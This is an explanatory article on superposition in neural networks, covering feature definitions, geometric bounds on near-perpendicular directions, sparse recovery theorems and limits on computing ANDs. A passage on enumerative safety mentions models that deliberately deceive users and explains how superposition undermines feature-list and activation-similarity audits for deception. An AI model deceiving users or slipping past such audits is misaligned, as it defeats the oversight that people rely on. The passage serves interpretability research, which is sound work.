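# Why a neural network can hold more features than dimensions, and why its weights do not list them

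## Neurons, dimensions, features and parameters

In artificial neural networks, superposition means storing more properties of an input in a layer than the layer has dimensions. Each property has its own direction, and the directions overlap, but their values can still be recovered as long as only a few of the properties are present at once. If a network stores properties this way, nobody can learn what it represents by examining its parts one at a time. This matters for mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained network computes in terms of its internal parts.

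A neural network turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a prediction of the next word, by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. A common choice is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. Training sets the weights, also called parameters, and afterwards they are the same for every input. The list of numbers that a layer produces, its activation vector, varies with the input. If the list has $m$ entries, the layer has $m$ dimensions, or width $m$, and its activation vector is a point in $m$-dimensional space. Each entry is the output of a single unit of the layer, called a neuron.

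A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a text being in French. Anyone with a network's file can count its weights and neurons, but the file does not list its features. Researchers have to infer them, and the definition of a feature is not entirely settled. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), most of them researchers at the AI company Anthropic, considered three definitions. The first, "any function of the input", seemed too broad because it would include "cat plus car", which looks like a mixture of two features, "cat" and "car". The second, "any property that humans understand", seemed too narrow because a network that predicts protein structures might rely on a chemical regularity that no chemist has noticed yet. They used the third, that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate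 a neuron, though they conceded that it is slightly circular.

### Four counts

Most current language models are transformers. For every token (a word or a piece of one), a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream and adds the result of its computation back in. Much of the computation happens in a part called the MLP, which expands what it reads into a longer list, applies the nonlinear function to each entry, and then shortens the result to the stream's length. The entries of that longer list are the neurons.

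These counts differ widely in the largest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Its residual stream has 1,600 dimensions. Each of its 48 layers has 6,400 neurons, about 307,000 in all. The model has roughly 1.5 billion parameters, since each neuron has 1,600 weights to read the stream and another 1,600 to write to it. The number of features is unknown.

In the claim that a model holds more features than dimensions, "dimensions" means the width at one place in the model, such as 1,600 for the residual stream or 6,400 for the neurons of one layer. The parameter count is irrelevant, because a model could have a thousand parameters for every feature and still have to fit its features into overlapping directions at each layer.

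Elhage and colleagues use the word "neuron" only where the network applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, which makes features more likely to align with the coordinates. The residual stream has no such function. One could rotate its coordinates at random and adjust the surrounding weights to match, and the model would behave as before. There is therefore no particular reason to expect any single coordinate of the stream to be meaningful.

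### The additive model

The usual picture of how features sit in an activation vector is a sum. Each feature $i$ has a direction $w_i$, which is a list of $m$ numbers, and on any given input it has a value $f_i$. The activation vector is then

$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_n w_n,$$

with $n$ features in $m$ dimensions. (The letters vary from paper to paper, and some authors use $m$ for the number of features.) Take a layer with two neurons, and let "is in French" have the direction $(1, 0)$ and "mentions a dog" the direction $(0, 1)$. A French text with a passing mention of a dog might have the values 1 and 0.5, which gives $h = (1, 0.5)$. Nothing in the formula stops $n$ from exceeding $m$, since a sum can have any number of terms. The difficulty lies in getting back from $h$ to the values.

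The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that real networks work approximately like this. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) defines it relative to a given set of properties. A layer satisfies the hypothesis for those properties if directions exist that make the formula approximately true across the data. The features themselves may be complicated functions of the input, such as whether a text is in French. Only the step from feature values to activation vector has to be linear. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Elhage and colleagues add an argument based on how networks are designed. Each layer begins by taking weighted sums, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in a single step if that feature lies along a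 direction.

The hypothesis leaves open, among other things, how to read the feature values back. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) split it into two claims that earlier work tended to treat as one. Linear representation is the claim that the additive formula holds. Linear accessibility is the further claim that each feature has a probe direction that recovers its value to within a small error when you multiply the activation vector by it, entry by entry, and add the products. The first claim does not guarantee the second, because a layer can hold features as a sum from which only a nonlinear procedure can recover them.

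It is also not obvious that there is only one right set of features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that the additive formula holds exactly, that only a few features are active on any input, that their values are recoverable, and that the inputs include a rich enough variety of feature combinations. They prove that any shorter list of directions that still reproduces the activations exactly must, on some input, use at least twice as many features as the original list uses on any input. In that sense the original list is the natural one. The theorem assumes the hypothesis, so it cannot show that real models satisfy it. Peng and colleagues remark that one might even take such a strong conclusion as evidence against it.

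Features are only approximately directions. If they were exactly directions, lengthening an activation vector should strengthen every feature in proportion without changing which features are present. But the research note *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites an experiment on an image classifier in which scaling the activations of one layer changed the label from "cougar" to "fire screen". The note says that networks probably use some nonlinear representations, though linear ones plausibly account for the vast majority of their behaviour.

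### Overlap and recovery

Prieto and colleagues define superposition by two conditions on a set of features. The first is interference: the direction of every feature in the set overlaps with that of at least one other. Overlap here means a nonzero inner product $\langle w_i, w_j \rangle$, the sum of the entry-by-entry products, which is zero exactly when two directions are perpendicular. The second condition is recoverability. There must be a single readout, a rule $\psi$ that takes the activation vector and estimates all the values, for which every feature in the set satisfies

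$$R_i^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(f_i - \psi(h)_i)^2\right]}{\mathrm{Var}[f_i]} \ge 1 - \varepsilon.$$

A score of 1 means perfect recovery, a score of 0 means the readout does no better than always guessing the feature's average, and $\varepsilon$ is a chosen tolerance. The readout may be nonlinear, but Prieto and colleagues call it linear superposition when a linear readout suffices.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives an example that involves both conditions. Three directions of length 1 lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so every pair has an inner product of $-1/2$. Feature values are zero or positive. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, measuring $h$ along the three directions gives $1$, $-1/2$ and $-1/2$. The two negative numbers are interference. A ReLU sets them to zero, so the readout of three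 features from two dimensions is exact. But if all three features are active with equal values, their contributions cancel and $h$ is zero, the same as for an input with no features. No readout can tell those two cases apart. Whether the second condition holds therefore depends on how often features occur together, which is why almost every result on superposition assumes sparsity, meaning that only a few features are active on any one input.

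A space of $m$ dimensions has room for at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions. If there are more features than dimensions, some must overlap, but this does not guarantee that their values can be recovered. Two overlapping features in a plane can meet the definition of superposition even though the plane has room for two perpendicular directions. Elhage and colleagues use the word more simply, for any case with more features than dimensions, which is the case that causes problems for interpretability.

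### Polysemantic neurons

Many neurons respond to several unrelated properties, or are "polysemantic", an observation that prompted much of this work. For example, some neurons in vision models fire for both poetry and dice. When researchers had GPT-4 write short explanations of GPT-2's roughly 307,000 neurons, the explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of them, under 2%. Superposition would account for this, since with more features than neurons, some neurons have to represent several features.

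Polysemantic neurons do not imply superposition. Suppose both directions in the two-neuron layer from before are rotated by 45 degrees. "Is in French" now has the direction $(0.71, 0.71)$ and "mentions a dog" has $(-0.71, 0.71)$. The same French text gives $h = (0.35, 1.06)$. Both neurons now respond to both properties, so both are polysemantic. But the inner product of the two directions is $-0.5 + 0.5 = 0$, so they are still perpendicular. Measuring $h$ along them returns the original values, 1 and 0.5, so there is no interference and no superposition. The rotation made the neurons polysemantic by moving the feature directions off the neuron axes, but it did not change the angle between those directions, which is what superposition depends on.

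*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives several reasons why a trained network might have polysemantic neurons without superposition, despite the incentive for features to line up with neurons. Training often stops at a solution that is good but untidy, and when features rarely occur together there is little pressure to keep them on separate neurons. Some computations also need neurons that mix features. For example, a network with four neurons can learn to multiply two numbers $x$ and $y$ by approximating $(x+y)^2$ and $(x-y)^2$ and taking a quarter of the difference. A researcher who varies $x$ and $y$ one at a time will find neurons that fire when either is large, although the problem has only two dimensions. Other possible causes in the note are nonlinear representations and memorised answers with no meaningful features behind them. The note doesn't demonstrate any of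 this in a real language model, and its author expects superposition to cause a substantial fraction of the polysemanticity people see. That seems fair, but polysemantic neurons alone are not enough to establish superposition in large models.

Messy neurons can still be useful. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's computations can be described with as few MLP neurons as entries of sparse autoencoders, the small networks that researchers train to find feature directions.

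### Where the idea came from

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky formally defined superposition. As *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) restates the definition, the representation of "A and B" is the representation of A plus the representation of B. This is the additive model, but it doesn't compare the number of features with the number of dimensions. That comparison came from sparse coding, a theory from neuroscience. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) studied codes for natural images that have more code elements than the input has dimensions. Because these elements overlap, encoding an image sparsely means selecting the few it needs, which is not a purely linear operation.

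The earliest work on superposition in artificial networks that Elhage and colleagues know of is about words with several meanings. Arora, Li and colleagues argued in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016) that the embedding of "tie" is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors its senses would have if each were its own word, with each sense weighted by how often it occurs. They tested this by merging pairs of unrelated words into artificial words and training embeddings for them. With ten merged pairs, the learned vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 to the predicted sums (1 would mean the same direction). The similarity stayed above 0.7 when merged words made up about 90% of the vocabulary.

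A vector can be written as a sum of other vectors in infinitely many ways, so the embedding of "tie" alone does not reveal the word's senses. "Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy" addresses this by finding about 2,000 directions in a 300-dimensional space, shared by all words, with each word using at most five. The directions for "tie" lay near words for clothing, sports results, electrical wiring and, probably by mistake, opera singers.

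Meanwhile, researchers studying individual neurons in vision models had come to suspect that polysemantic neurons resulted from something similar. Elhage and colleagues connected the two lines of research in 2022. They trained small networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen, and the networks stored more features than they had dimensions.

### The wish for a complete list

Part of the motive was safety. Testing cannot establish that a model will never, say, deliberately deceive its users, because tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to try. With a complete list of the model's features, an auditor could go through the list and claim that the model has no feature for the dangerous behaviour. Researchers call this hope enumerative safety. In a network without superposition, where every feature had its own neuron, the list of neurons would already be the list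 of features.

A note in a later version of the paper by Elhage and colleagues qualifies the claim. A model that represents the world will also have to represent bad behaviour, for example to follow the plot of a crime novel. The absence of a "deceptive behaviour" feature is therefore unlikely, and it is not quite what an auditor wants. It would be more useful to show that no deception features take part in certain circuits, the groups of connected features that carry out a particular computation. This is harder to establish because it requires an account of the connections as well as a list of the features.

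Superposition also makes simpler checks less reliable. An auditor without a list of features might compare a new activation vector with vectors from known examples of deception and flag it when they point in similar directions. But if unrelated features overlap, the vectors can be similar for reasons that have nothing to do with deception.

Both forms of the claim require a complete list, which is hard to get because some features are rare. Elhage and colleagues note that language models contain information about people like themselves, who have only a modest public presence and whose names presumably appear in fewer than one in a million tokens. An auditor could still learn a great deal about a model from a list that covered only the common features, but could not use it to show that a dangerous feature is absent.

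## Proofs about how many features a layer can store

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest example of superposition has two features and a layer of width one. Each feature is either present, with value 1, or absent, with value 0. Each is present with probability $p$, independently of the other. The layer gives them opposite directions, $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = -1$, so its activation is a single number:

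$$h = f_1 - f_2.$$

Shi and colleagues compare this with the alternative of not sharing. In that case the layer stores $f_1$ exactly and drops $f_2$, and the readout always answers 0 for the dropped feature. That answer is off by 1 whenever $f_2$ is present, so the expected squared error is $p$. (Guessing the average instead of 0 lowers this to $p(1-p)$, which is hardly different when $p$ is small.)

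When the features share the dimension, the readout estimates $f_1$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $f_2$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. If only $f_1$ is present, $h = 1$ and the estimates are 1 and 0. If only $f_2$ is present, $h = -1$ and they are 0 and 1. If neither is present, both are 0. These estimates are all correct. The readout fails only when both features are present, because they cancel and both estimates are 0. This happens with probability $p^2$ and gives a squared error of 1 on each feature, so the expected total error is $2p^2$. Sharing therefore has a lower expected error than dropping one feature whenever $p$ is below one half. At $p = 0.01$, the expected error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 with dropping, which is fifty times larger.

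A linear readout cannot do this. Its estimate of $f_1$ has the form $ah + c$, so it rises by $a$ when $f_1$ appears and falls by the same $a$ when $f_2$ appears. The share of variance that the best such readout explains is the squared correlation between $f_1$ and $h$. Their covariance is $p(1-p)$, and $h$ has variance $2p(1-p)$, so

$$R^2 = \frac{[p(1-p)]^2}{p(1-p)\cdot 2p(1-p)} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

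The probability cancels, so rarer features are no easier to read with a linear readout. The ReLU readout, however, has $R^2 = 1 - p/(1-p)$, which is about 0.99 at $p = 0.01$. A linear probe fitted to this layer would therefore get a mediocre score for a feature that the layer stores almost perfectly.

### Three features in a plane

With the three directions at 120 degrees described earlier, the feature values can be read exactly when only one feature is active. But the three directions add up to zero, so raising all three feature values by the same amount leaves $h$ unchanged.

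*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colours, where the features are the amounts of red, green and blue. A dark red with values $(1/3, 0, 0)$ lands on the same point of the plane as a salmon with values $(1, 2/3, 2/3)$, so no readout can separate them. But if every colour contains at most two of the three components, the smallest value is always zero, so each point of the plane corresponds to a single colour.

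A readout may still fail to find that colour. Suppose the values are $(1, 0.2, 0)$. Measuring $h$ along the three directions gives $0.9$, $-0.3$ and $-0.6$. The ReLU turns this into $(0.9, 0, 0)$ and loses the second feature. A readout that uses the rule about two components can instead subtract the smallest measurement from all three, which gives $(1.5, 0.3, 0)$, and multiply by two thirds to get exactly the original values, $(1, 0.2, 0)$. The activation vector did contain the second feature, and this readout recovered it by comparing the measurements with one another.

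### Room for nearly perpendicular directions

A space of $m$ dimensions can hold at most $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, because none of them is a combination of the others and no larger set has that property. Many more directions can fit if small overlaps are allowed. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains that two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular, with an overlap of order $1/\sqrt{m}$.

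To see why, build each direction from $m$ coin flips, with every coordinate equal to $+1/\sqrt{m}$ or $-1/\sqrt{m}$. The inner product of two such directions is the average of $m$ random signs, which mostly cancel. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages, shows how unlikely a large value is:

$$\Pr\big[\,|\langle w_i, w_j\rangle| > \mu\,\big] \le 2e^{-m\mu^2/2}.$$

A set of $n$ random directions has fewer than $n^2/2$ pairs, so the chance that at least one pair overlaps by more than $\mu$ is below $n^2 e^{-m\mu^2/2}$, as Garg and colleagues show in their proof. If this bound is less than 1, some set of $n$ directions exists in which every overlap is at most $\mu$. So $n$ can be as large as $e^{m\mu^2/4}$.

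With 4,096 dimensions and overlaps of up to $1/8$, this gives $e^{16}$, or about 8.9 million directions. The number grows exponentially with the width, so doubling the width squares it, to about 79 trillion.

### The smallest possible overlap

There is also a limit in the other direction. Take $n$ directions of length 1 and write all their inner products into an $n \times n$ matrix. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to $n$. Because the directions lie in $m$ dimensions, at most $m$ eigenvalues differ from zero. If $m$ numbers add up to $n$, their squares add up to at least $n^2/m$, which happens when they are all equal. And the squares of the eigenvalues have the same sum as the squares of the matrix entries. Subtracting the $n$ ones on the diagonal leaves the total-overlap bound:

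$$\sum_{i \ne j} \langle w_i, w_j\rangle^2 \;\ge\; \frac{n(n-m)}{m}.$$

The sum has $n(n-1)$ terms, and the largest term is at least as big as the average. This gives the Welch bound on the worst pair:

$$\max_{i \ne j} |\langle w_i, w_j\rangle| \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}}.$$

The three directions at 120 degrees meet both bounds exactly. Their six ordered pairs each contribute $1/4$, for a total of $1.5$, which equals the bound $3(3-2)/2$. The inner product of each pair has absolute value $1/2$, which equals the Welch bound.

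For a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, the Welch bound is about 0.01559. Known constructions come close to it by using many sets of 4,096 perpendicular directions, arranged so that any two directions from different sets overlap by exactly $1/\sqrt{4096} = 1/64$, or 0.015625. Mathematicians call such sets mutually unbiased bases. *Complex Lines with Restricted Angles* (2013) credits the original construction to Cameron and Seidel. *Association schemes related to universally optimal configurations* (2008) derives the bases from Kerdock codes, a family of error-correcting codes, and gives their maximum number in $m$ dimensions as $m/2 + 1$. In 4,096 dimensions that is 2,049 bases, or 8,392,704 directions, which is more than the million needed. The smallest achievable maximum overlap for a million directions therefore lies between about 0.01559 and 0.015625.

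Random directions have a typical overlap of the same size, $1/64$. Their worst overlap is larger, because a million directions form 500 billion pairs, and some of those overlap much more than usual by chance. The inequality above guarantees, with a probability of about 99%, that no pair's overlap exceeds $0.125$. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013) derives the limiting distribution of the smallest angle between random directions. For this number of directions and dimensions, it corresponds to a worst overlap of about 0.11, seven times the best possible value.

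On average, though, random directions interfere about as little as any others. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, generated seven random sets of directions and calculated the average squared interference for each set under the best linear readout. All seven were within 0.05% of the theoretical minimum. So a trained network's being close to that minimum is not evidence that training found an efficient arrangement.

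Borobia and colleagues also prove that the bound still holds when the readout uses different directions from the ones that store the features, as long as each readout responds to its own feature with strength 1. Without that condition, shrinking the readout could make the interference arbitrarily small, but it would shrink the signal too.

### Reading sums with one linear readout

A layer normally has several features active at once, and their interference adds up. For example, 64 of the 8.4 million directions with overlaps of exactly $1/64$ can all overlap positively with another direction $v$. If the features on those 64 are active and the feature on $v$ is absent, the readout along $v$ is $64 \times 1/64 = 1$, the same as if the feature on $v$ were the only one active. Fitting many directions into a space therefore doesn't guarantee that features can be read from their sums.

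Garg and colleagues ask how wide a layer must be for one fixed linear readout to recover each of $n$ features to within an error $\varepsilon$. The readout must work on every input with at most $k$ active features, whose values lie between $-1$ and $1$. A width of order $k^2 \log n$ is enough. If no two directions overlap by more than $\varepsilon/k$, the total interference from $k$ active features is at most $\varepsilon$. By the coin-flip argument, such directions exist once the width $m$ is a constant times $(k/\varepsilon)^2 \log n$. For a fixed $k$, the number of features can still grow exponentially with the width.

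They also prove a harder result, that the width must be at least of order $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{n}{k}$, so no arrangement does much better. The readout can use a separate set of probe directions, so two features can have almost parallel directions and still be easy to read, as long as each probe is nearly perpendicular to the other feature's direction. Showing that some of the stored directions must overlap is therefore not enough to prove the bound.

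The proof therefore uses the matrix of every probe's response to every feature, which has rank at most $m$ and diagonal entries close to 1. A theorem by Noga Alon implies that if $m$ is too small, every sufficiently large group of features contains a pair in which one interferes with the other by more than $\varepsilon/k$. Turán's theorem, from graph theory, then implies that there are enough such pairs for some probe to have at least $2k$ interfering features. At least $k$ of these shift the probe's reading in the same direction, so an input on which only $k$ of those features are active produces an error above $\varepsilon$.

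Garg and colleagues also prove that adding a bias and a ReLU to the readout doesn't change this asymptotically. A ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so it cannot correctly separate two cases that the linear measurement has put in the wrong order.

### Sparse optimisation

Other readouts avoid the square. In the plane, the readout that subtracted the smallest measurement was in effect choosing, among all the nonnegative values that would produce the same $h$, those with the smallest total. Basis pursuit, a method from the field of compressed sensing, extends this idea to values of either sign. Among all lists of feature values that would produce the observed activation vector, it picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. Results by Candès, Tao, Donoho and others from 2006 show that with suitable directions this recovers every list with at most $k$ nonzero values exactly,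 from a width of order

$$k \log \frac{n}{k}.$$

With a million features, of which 100 are active, $k\log(n/k)$ is about 920 and $k^2 \log n$ is about 138,000. The constant factors also matter, but the ratio between the two grows roughly in proportion to $k$.

Small overlaps alone don't guarantee that basis pursuit works. The usual sufficient condition is that the directions in any small group behave almost as if they were perpendicular. Random directions satisfy this condition with high probability.

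The method also needs more computation than a single layer performs, because it solves an optimisation problem for each input. A deep network might still be able to use it, since Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, cites a proof that transformers can implement related iterative procedures. Whether trained language models do so is an empirical question.

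### Most inputs instead of every input

The $k^2$ comes from requiring success on every possible input, including one whose active features all interfere in the same direction. In that case, $k$ overlaps of size $1/\sqrt{m}$ add up to $k/\sqrt{m}$. On a typical input, some interference is positive and some negative, and with random signs the sum is only about $\sqrt{k/m}$.

Vompa turns this into a guarantee. Fix a set of $k$ active features and draw the directions at random. Without noise, the chance that a linear readout errs by $\varepsilon$ or more on any of the $n$ features is at most $\delta$, provided that

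$$m \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2} \ln\frac{2n}{\delta}.$$

So a width proportional to $k$ is also enough for a linear readout that may occasionally fail. With a million features, a tolerance of one half and a failure rate of 1%, a layer of 4,096 dimensions can support 26 active features. Vompa tested a slightly more accurate approximation on simulated layers of 64 to 512 dimensions, with 40,000 trials for each combination of settings. It predicted the failure rate closely when failures were rare.

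Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, replace the bound with an exact threshold. They assume random directions, a random set of $k$ active features with value 1, and a readout that measures along each feature's direction and compares the result with a common cutoff. For large $k$ and $n$, this readout gets every feature right with high probability if the width is above

$$k\left(\sqrt{2\ln k} + \sqrt{2\ln(n-k)}\right)^2,$$

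and fails if it is below. The term with $k$ comes from the active features, the weakest of which must stay above the cutoff, and the term with $n-k$ from the inactive ones, the strongest of which must stay below it.

Li and colleagues compare this with two sparse-optimisation methods, basis pursuit and the Lasso, which trades accuracy against sparsity. The table shows what the formulas give for a million features with random directions in 4,096 dimensions. The formulas are exact only in the limit of large sizes, so the last column is approximate.

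| Readout | Must succeed on | Width needed | Active features in 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, with cutoff | every input | order $k^2\log n$ | at least 4 |
| Linear, with cutoff | nearly every random input | $k(\sqrt{2\ln k}+\sqrt{2\ln (n-k)})^2$ | about 60 |
| Lasso | nearly every random input | $2k\ln (n-k)$ | about 150 |
| Basis pursuit, nonnegative values | nearly every random input | $2k\ln(n/k)$ | about 250 |

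In this example, relaxing the demand from every input to nearly every input gains more than replacing the linear readout with an optimiser.

The figure of 60 requires the cutoff. Shi and colleagues show that if features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, no purely linear readout explains more than $m/n$ of their variance on average. This limit is the one half derived above for $h = f_1 - f_2$, and it is 0.4% for a million features in 4,096 dimensions, however sparse the features are.

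The two results are compatible because they measure different things. With ten active features, the interference on a typical reading is about 0.05. This is far below one half, so a cutoff there almost always correctly identifies whether a feature is present. But a feature present on one input in 100,000 has a variance of 0.00001, and interference of 0.05 on the other inputs produces a squared error more than 200 times as large. The cutoff removes that error by setting small readings to zero.

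### Finding which features are active

Ivanitskiy and colleagues study the readout from the small networks of Elhage and colleagues, $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$, where the columns of $W$ are the feature directions and $b$ is a list of biases. They let each feature be 0 or 1 and require only that the output be positive for exactly the active features, which they call support recovery.

If each feature is active independently at random, the readout succeeds with high probability when the expected number of active features is at most on the order of $m/\log n$. The directions must also have small overlaps and be spread evenly over the space. If the readout must succeed on every input with at most $k$ active features, the limit on $k$ drops to the order of $\sqrt{m}$ for the most evenly spread arrangements, in which every pair of directions has the same overlap, equal to the Welch bound. For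 random directions, the guarantee covers $k$ up to the order of $\sqrt{m/\log n}$.

The every-input result rests on a test that one can carry out on any given set of directions. Consider one feature with a direction of length 1. Its reading is highest while it is absent if the $k$ features with the largest positive overlaps are active. Its reading is lowest while it is present if the $k-1$ features with the most negative overlaps are active too. A bias that separates present from absent exists exactly when the first number is below the second:

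$$\text{(sum of the } k \text{ largest positive overlaps)} \;<\; 1 - \text{(sum of the } k-1 \text{ largest negative overlaps, in size)}.$$

For the 8.4 million directions with overlaps of $1/64$, this holds when $(2k-1)/64$ is less than 1, so $k$ can be as large as 32. A single ReLU layer can therefore identify any 32 active features out of 8.4 million from 4,096 numbers. The comparable condition in compressed sensing is hard to check for a given set of directions.

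The rates $m/\log n$ and $\sqrt{m}$ can mislead at realistic sizes. For the same 8.4 million directions and a failure rate of 1%, the theorem for random inputs guarantees success for only about 13 active features on average, while the other theorem guarantees 32 on every input. For a million random directions, whose worst overlap is about 0.11, the random-input theorem guarantees nothing at this width, but the threshold found by Li and colleagues suggests that such a layer can handle about 60. The random-input theorem's guarantees are conservative, so a low figure doesn't mean the layer would fail.

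### Numerical precision

Nothing so far has limited how precisely a layer can store a number. With unlimited precision, a single coordinate could encode any amount of information in its decimal places, so width alone would not limit how much the layer can store. For finite precision, Shi and colleagues show that the layer has at most $(1 + 2R/\delta)^m$ distinguishable states if each of its $m$ coordinates lies between $-R$ and $R$ and values closer together than $\delta$ are indistinguishable.

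This is rarely the tightest limit. Specifying which 100 of a million features are active takes about 1,470 bits, and 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each contain 65,536 bits. Precision becomes the obstacle when one tries to make the layer very narrow. Li and colleagues describe a code that stores any $k$ active features in only $2k$ numbers. It labels the features $1, 2, 3, \dots$ and stores the coefficients of the polynomial

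$$\prod_{l \,\in\, \text{active}} (y - l)^2.$$

The polynomial is zero at the label of every active feature and at least 1 at every other label, so evaluating it at a feature's label shows whether that feature is active. With 100 active features out of a million, 200 numbers would be enough, but some of them could have about 1,200 digits, while the polynomial's value at an inactive feature's label could have fewer than 260. Even a tiny relative rounding error in the largest numbers would be far larger than that value, so the active features could no longer be recovered.

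This code is not additive, since the polynomial for two features is not the sum of their separate polynomials. Storing features as a sum of directions takes more dimensions but tolerates small errors, because a small change in the activation vector causes only a small change in each reading. Vompa calculates how much random noise on each coordinate the linear readout can withstand and finds that this amount shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\log n}$, so going from a million features to a trillion reduces it by a factor of only about 1.4.

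### Assumptions about sparsity and the readout

Most of these theorems assume that the number of active features, $k$, is known and that every other feature is exactly zero. Nobody knows $k$ for a language model, and real features might also be weakly active. A thousand features with value 0.1 cause about as much typical interference as ten with value 1, so a layer could still work with them present. But a readout with a cutoff of one half would miss all thousand. Ivanitskiy and colleagues restrict feature values to 0 and 1 to exclude such cases.

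The results that need only a width proportional to $k$ for a linear readout also assume that which features are active is independent of their directions. In text, related properties tend to occur together. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which may have similar directions, so that each strengthens the reading of the other. This helps with ordinary sentences but could cause errors in a sentence about Christmas in July. The theorems that hold for every input cover such cases, but they require the larger width.

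All the readouts described here use known feature directions, which are either random or designed by a mathematician. Training may produce other arrangements. A researcher who has only the activation vectors must first find the directions, which is a separate problem with its own conditions.

The theorems also allow a separate readout for each feature. The next layer of a network has a limited number of neurons, and each makes one linear measurement. As Garg and colleagues observe, the layer therefore can't extract exponentially many features one by one, even if each is easy to read. It has to compute something from them, and computing new features in superposition has stricter limits than storing features.

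## Proofs about how many features a network can compute

### The AND of two stored features

Suppose a layer stores "is in French" and "mentions a dog", and the network needs a new feature, "is in French and mentions a dog". This is the logical AND of the two, with value 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. A linear readout of the stored features cannot provide it. Such a readout has the form $r = af_1 + bf_2 + c$, so its values on the four possible inputs always satisfy

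$$r(1,1) + r(0,0) = r(1,0) + r(0,1).$$

For the AND, the left side should be 1 and the right side 0, so every linear readout is off by at least $1/4$ on some input. But a single neuron can compute the AND exactly on all four inputs, as $\mathrm{ReLU}(f_1 + f_2 - 1)$.

Using one neuron per AND soon becomes too expensive. A thousand features form 499,500 pairs, and a million features form 500 billion.

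The stored vector does contain enough information for all of them. Li and colleagues consider a layer with random feature directions and read each AND by adding the readings of its two features and comparing the sum with a common cutoff. The cutoff must lie below the sum of the two weakest active readings and above the sum of the strongest active and the strongest inactive reading. The required width is

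$$k\left(3\sqrt{2\ln k} + \sqrt{2\ln(n-k)}\right)^2.$$

With a million features in 4,096 dimensions, this allows about 25 active features, compared with about 60 for only reading the features themselves. But this scheme uses a separate readout unit for every AND, so a network would need 500 billion readout units to implement it. The number of features a network can compute therefore depends on its neurons and weights as well as the width of the vector it starts from.

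### Counting parameter settings

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved a lower bound on the number of parameters a network needs to compute the AND of each of $N$ pairs of features and deliver each result at its assigned output, out of $N$ numbered outputs. The same architecture must be able to carry out all $N!$ possible assignments, given suitable parameters for each.

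Different assignments need different parameters. To see why, activate only the two features of one pair. That pair's AND is then the only one equal to 1, so the output that responds is the one assigned to it. Repeating this for all $N$ pairs reveals the whole assignment. Parameters with $B$ bits in total have $2^B$ possible settings, so $2^B$ must be at least $N!$, which gives

$$B \ge \log_2 N! \approx N\log_2 N - 1.44N.$$

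Adler and Shavit present the proof as a story in which Alice encodes a message as an assignment and sends Bob only the network's parameters. Bob runs the network on the $N$ test inputs, works out the assignment and decodes the message. If the parameters were usually shorter than the message, Alice and Bob could compress arbitrary messages, which is impossible.

This version also covers networks that make mistakes. If the network is wrong on up to 10% of the test inputs, Alice uses only assignments that differ from one another on more than 20% of those inputs, so Bob can still identify the right one as the closest match. At least $(0.8N)!$ such assignments exist, so the number of bits is still of order $N\log N$. The errors have to be counted on these $N$ inputs, because if the test included every pair and $N$ were a small fraction of all pairs, a network that always answered 0 would be right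 almost every time.

The argument doesn't depend on the activation function or on how the network represents its features. It even applies to programs that are not neural networks. To turn it into a limit on width, Adler and Shavit assume a fixed number of layers, each with an $m \times m$ matrix of weights, and a fixed number of bits per weight. The total number of bits is then proportional to $m^2$, so $N$ can be at most of order

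$$\frac{m^2}{\log m}.$$

At width 4,096, ignoring constants, this is $4096^2/12$, or about 1.4 million. The table compares it with the number of directions that the coin-flip argument guarantees for storage.

| Width $m$ | Directions with overlaps of at most $1/8$ | $m^2/\log_2 m$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 8.9 million | 1.4 million |
| 8,192 | 79 trillion | 5.2 million |
| 16,384 | $6 \times 10^{27}$ | 19 million |

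The constants could reverse the order in the first row. Two layers of 16-bit weights contain 537 million bits, enough by the exact count to specify an assignment of about 23 million ANDs. But doubling the width squares the number of directions, while multiplying the number of computable ANDs by slightly less than four.

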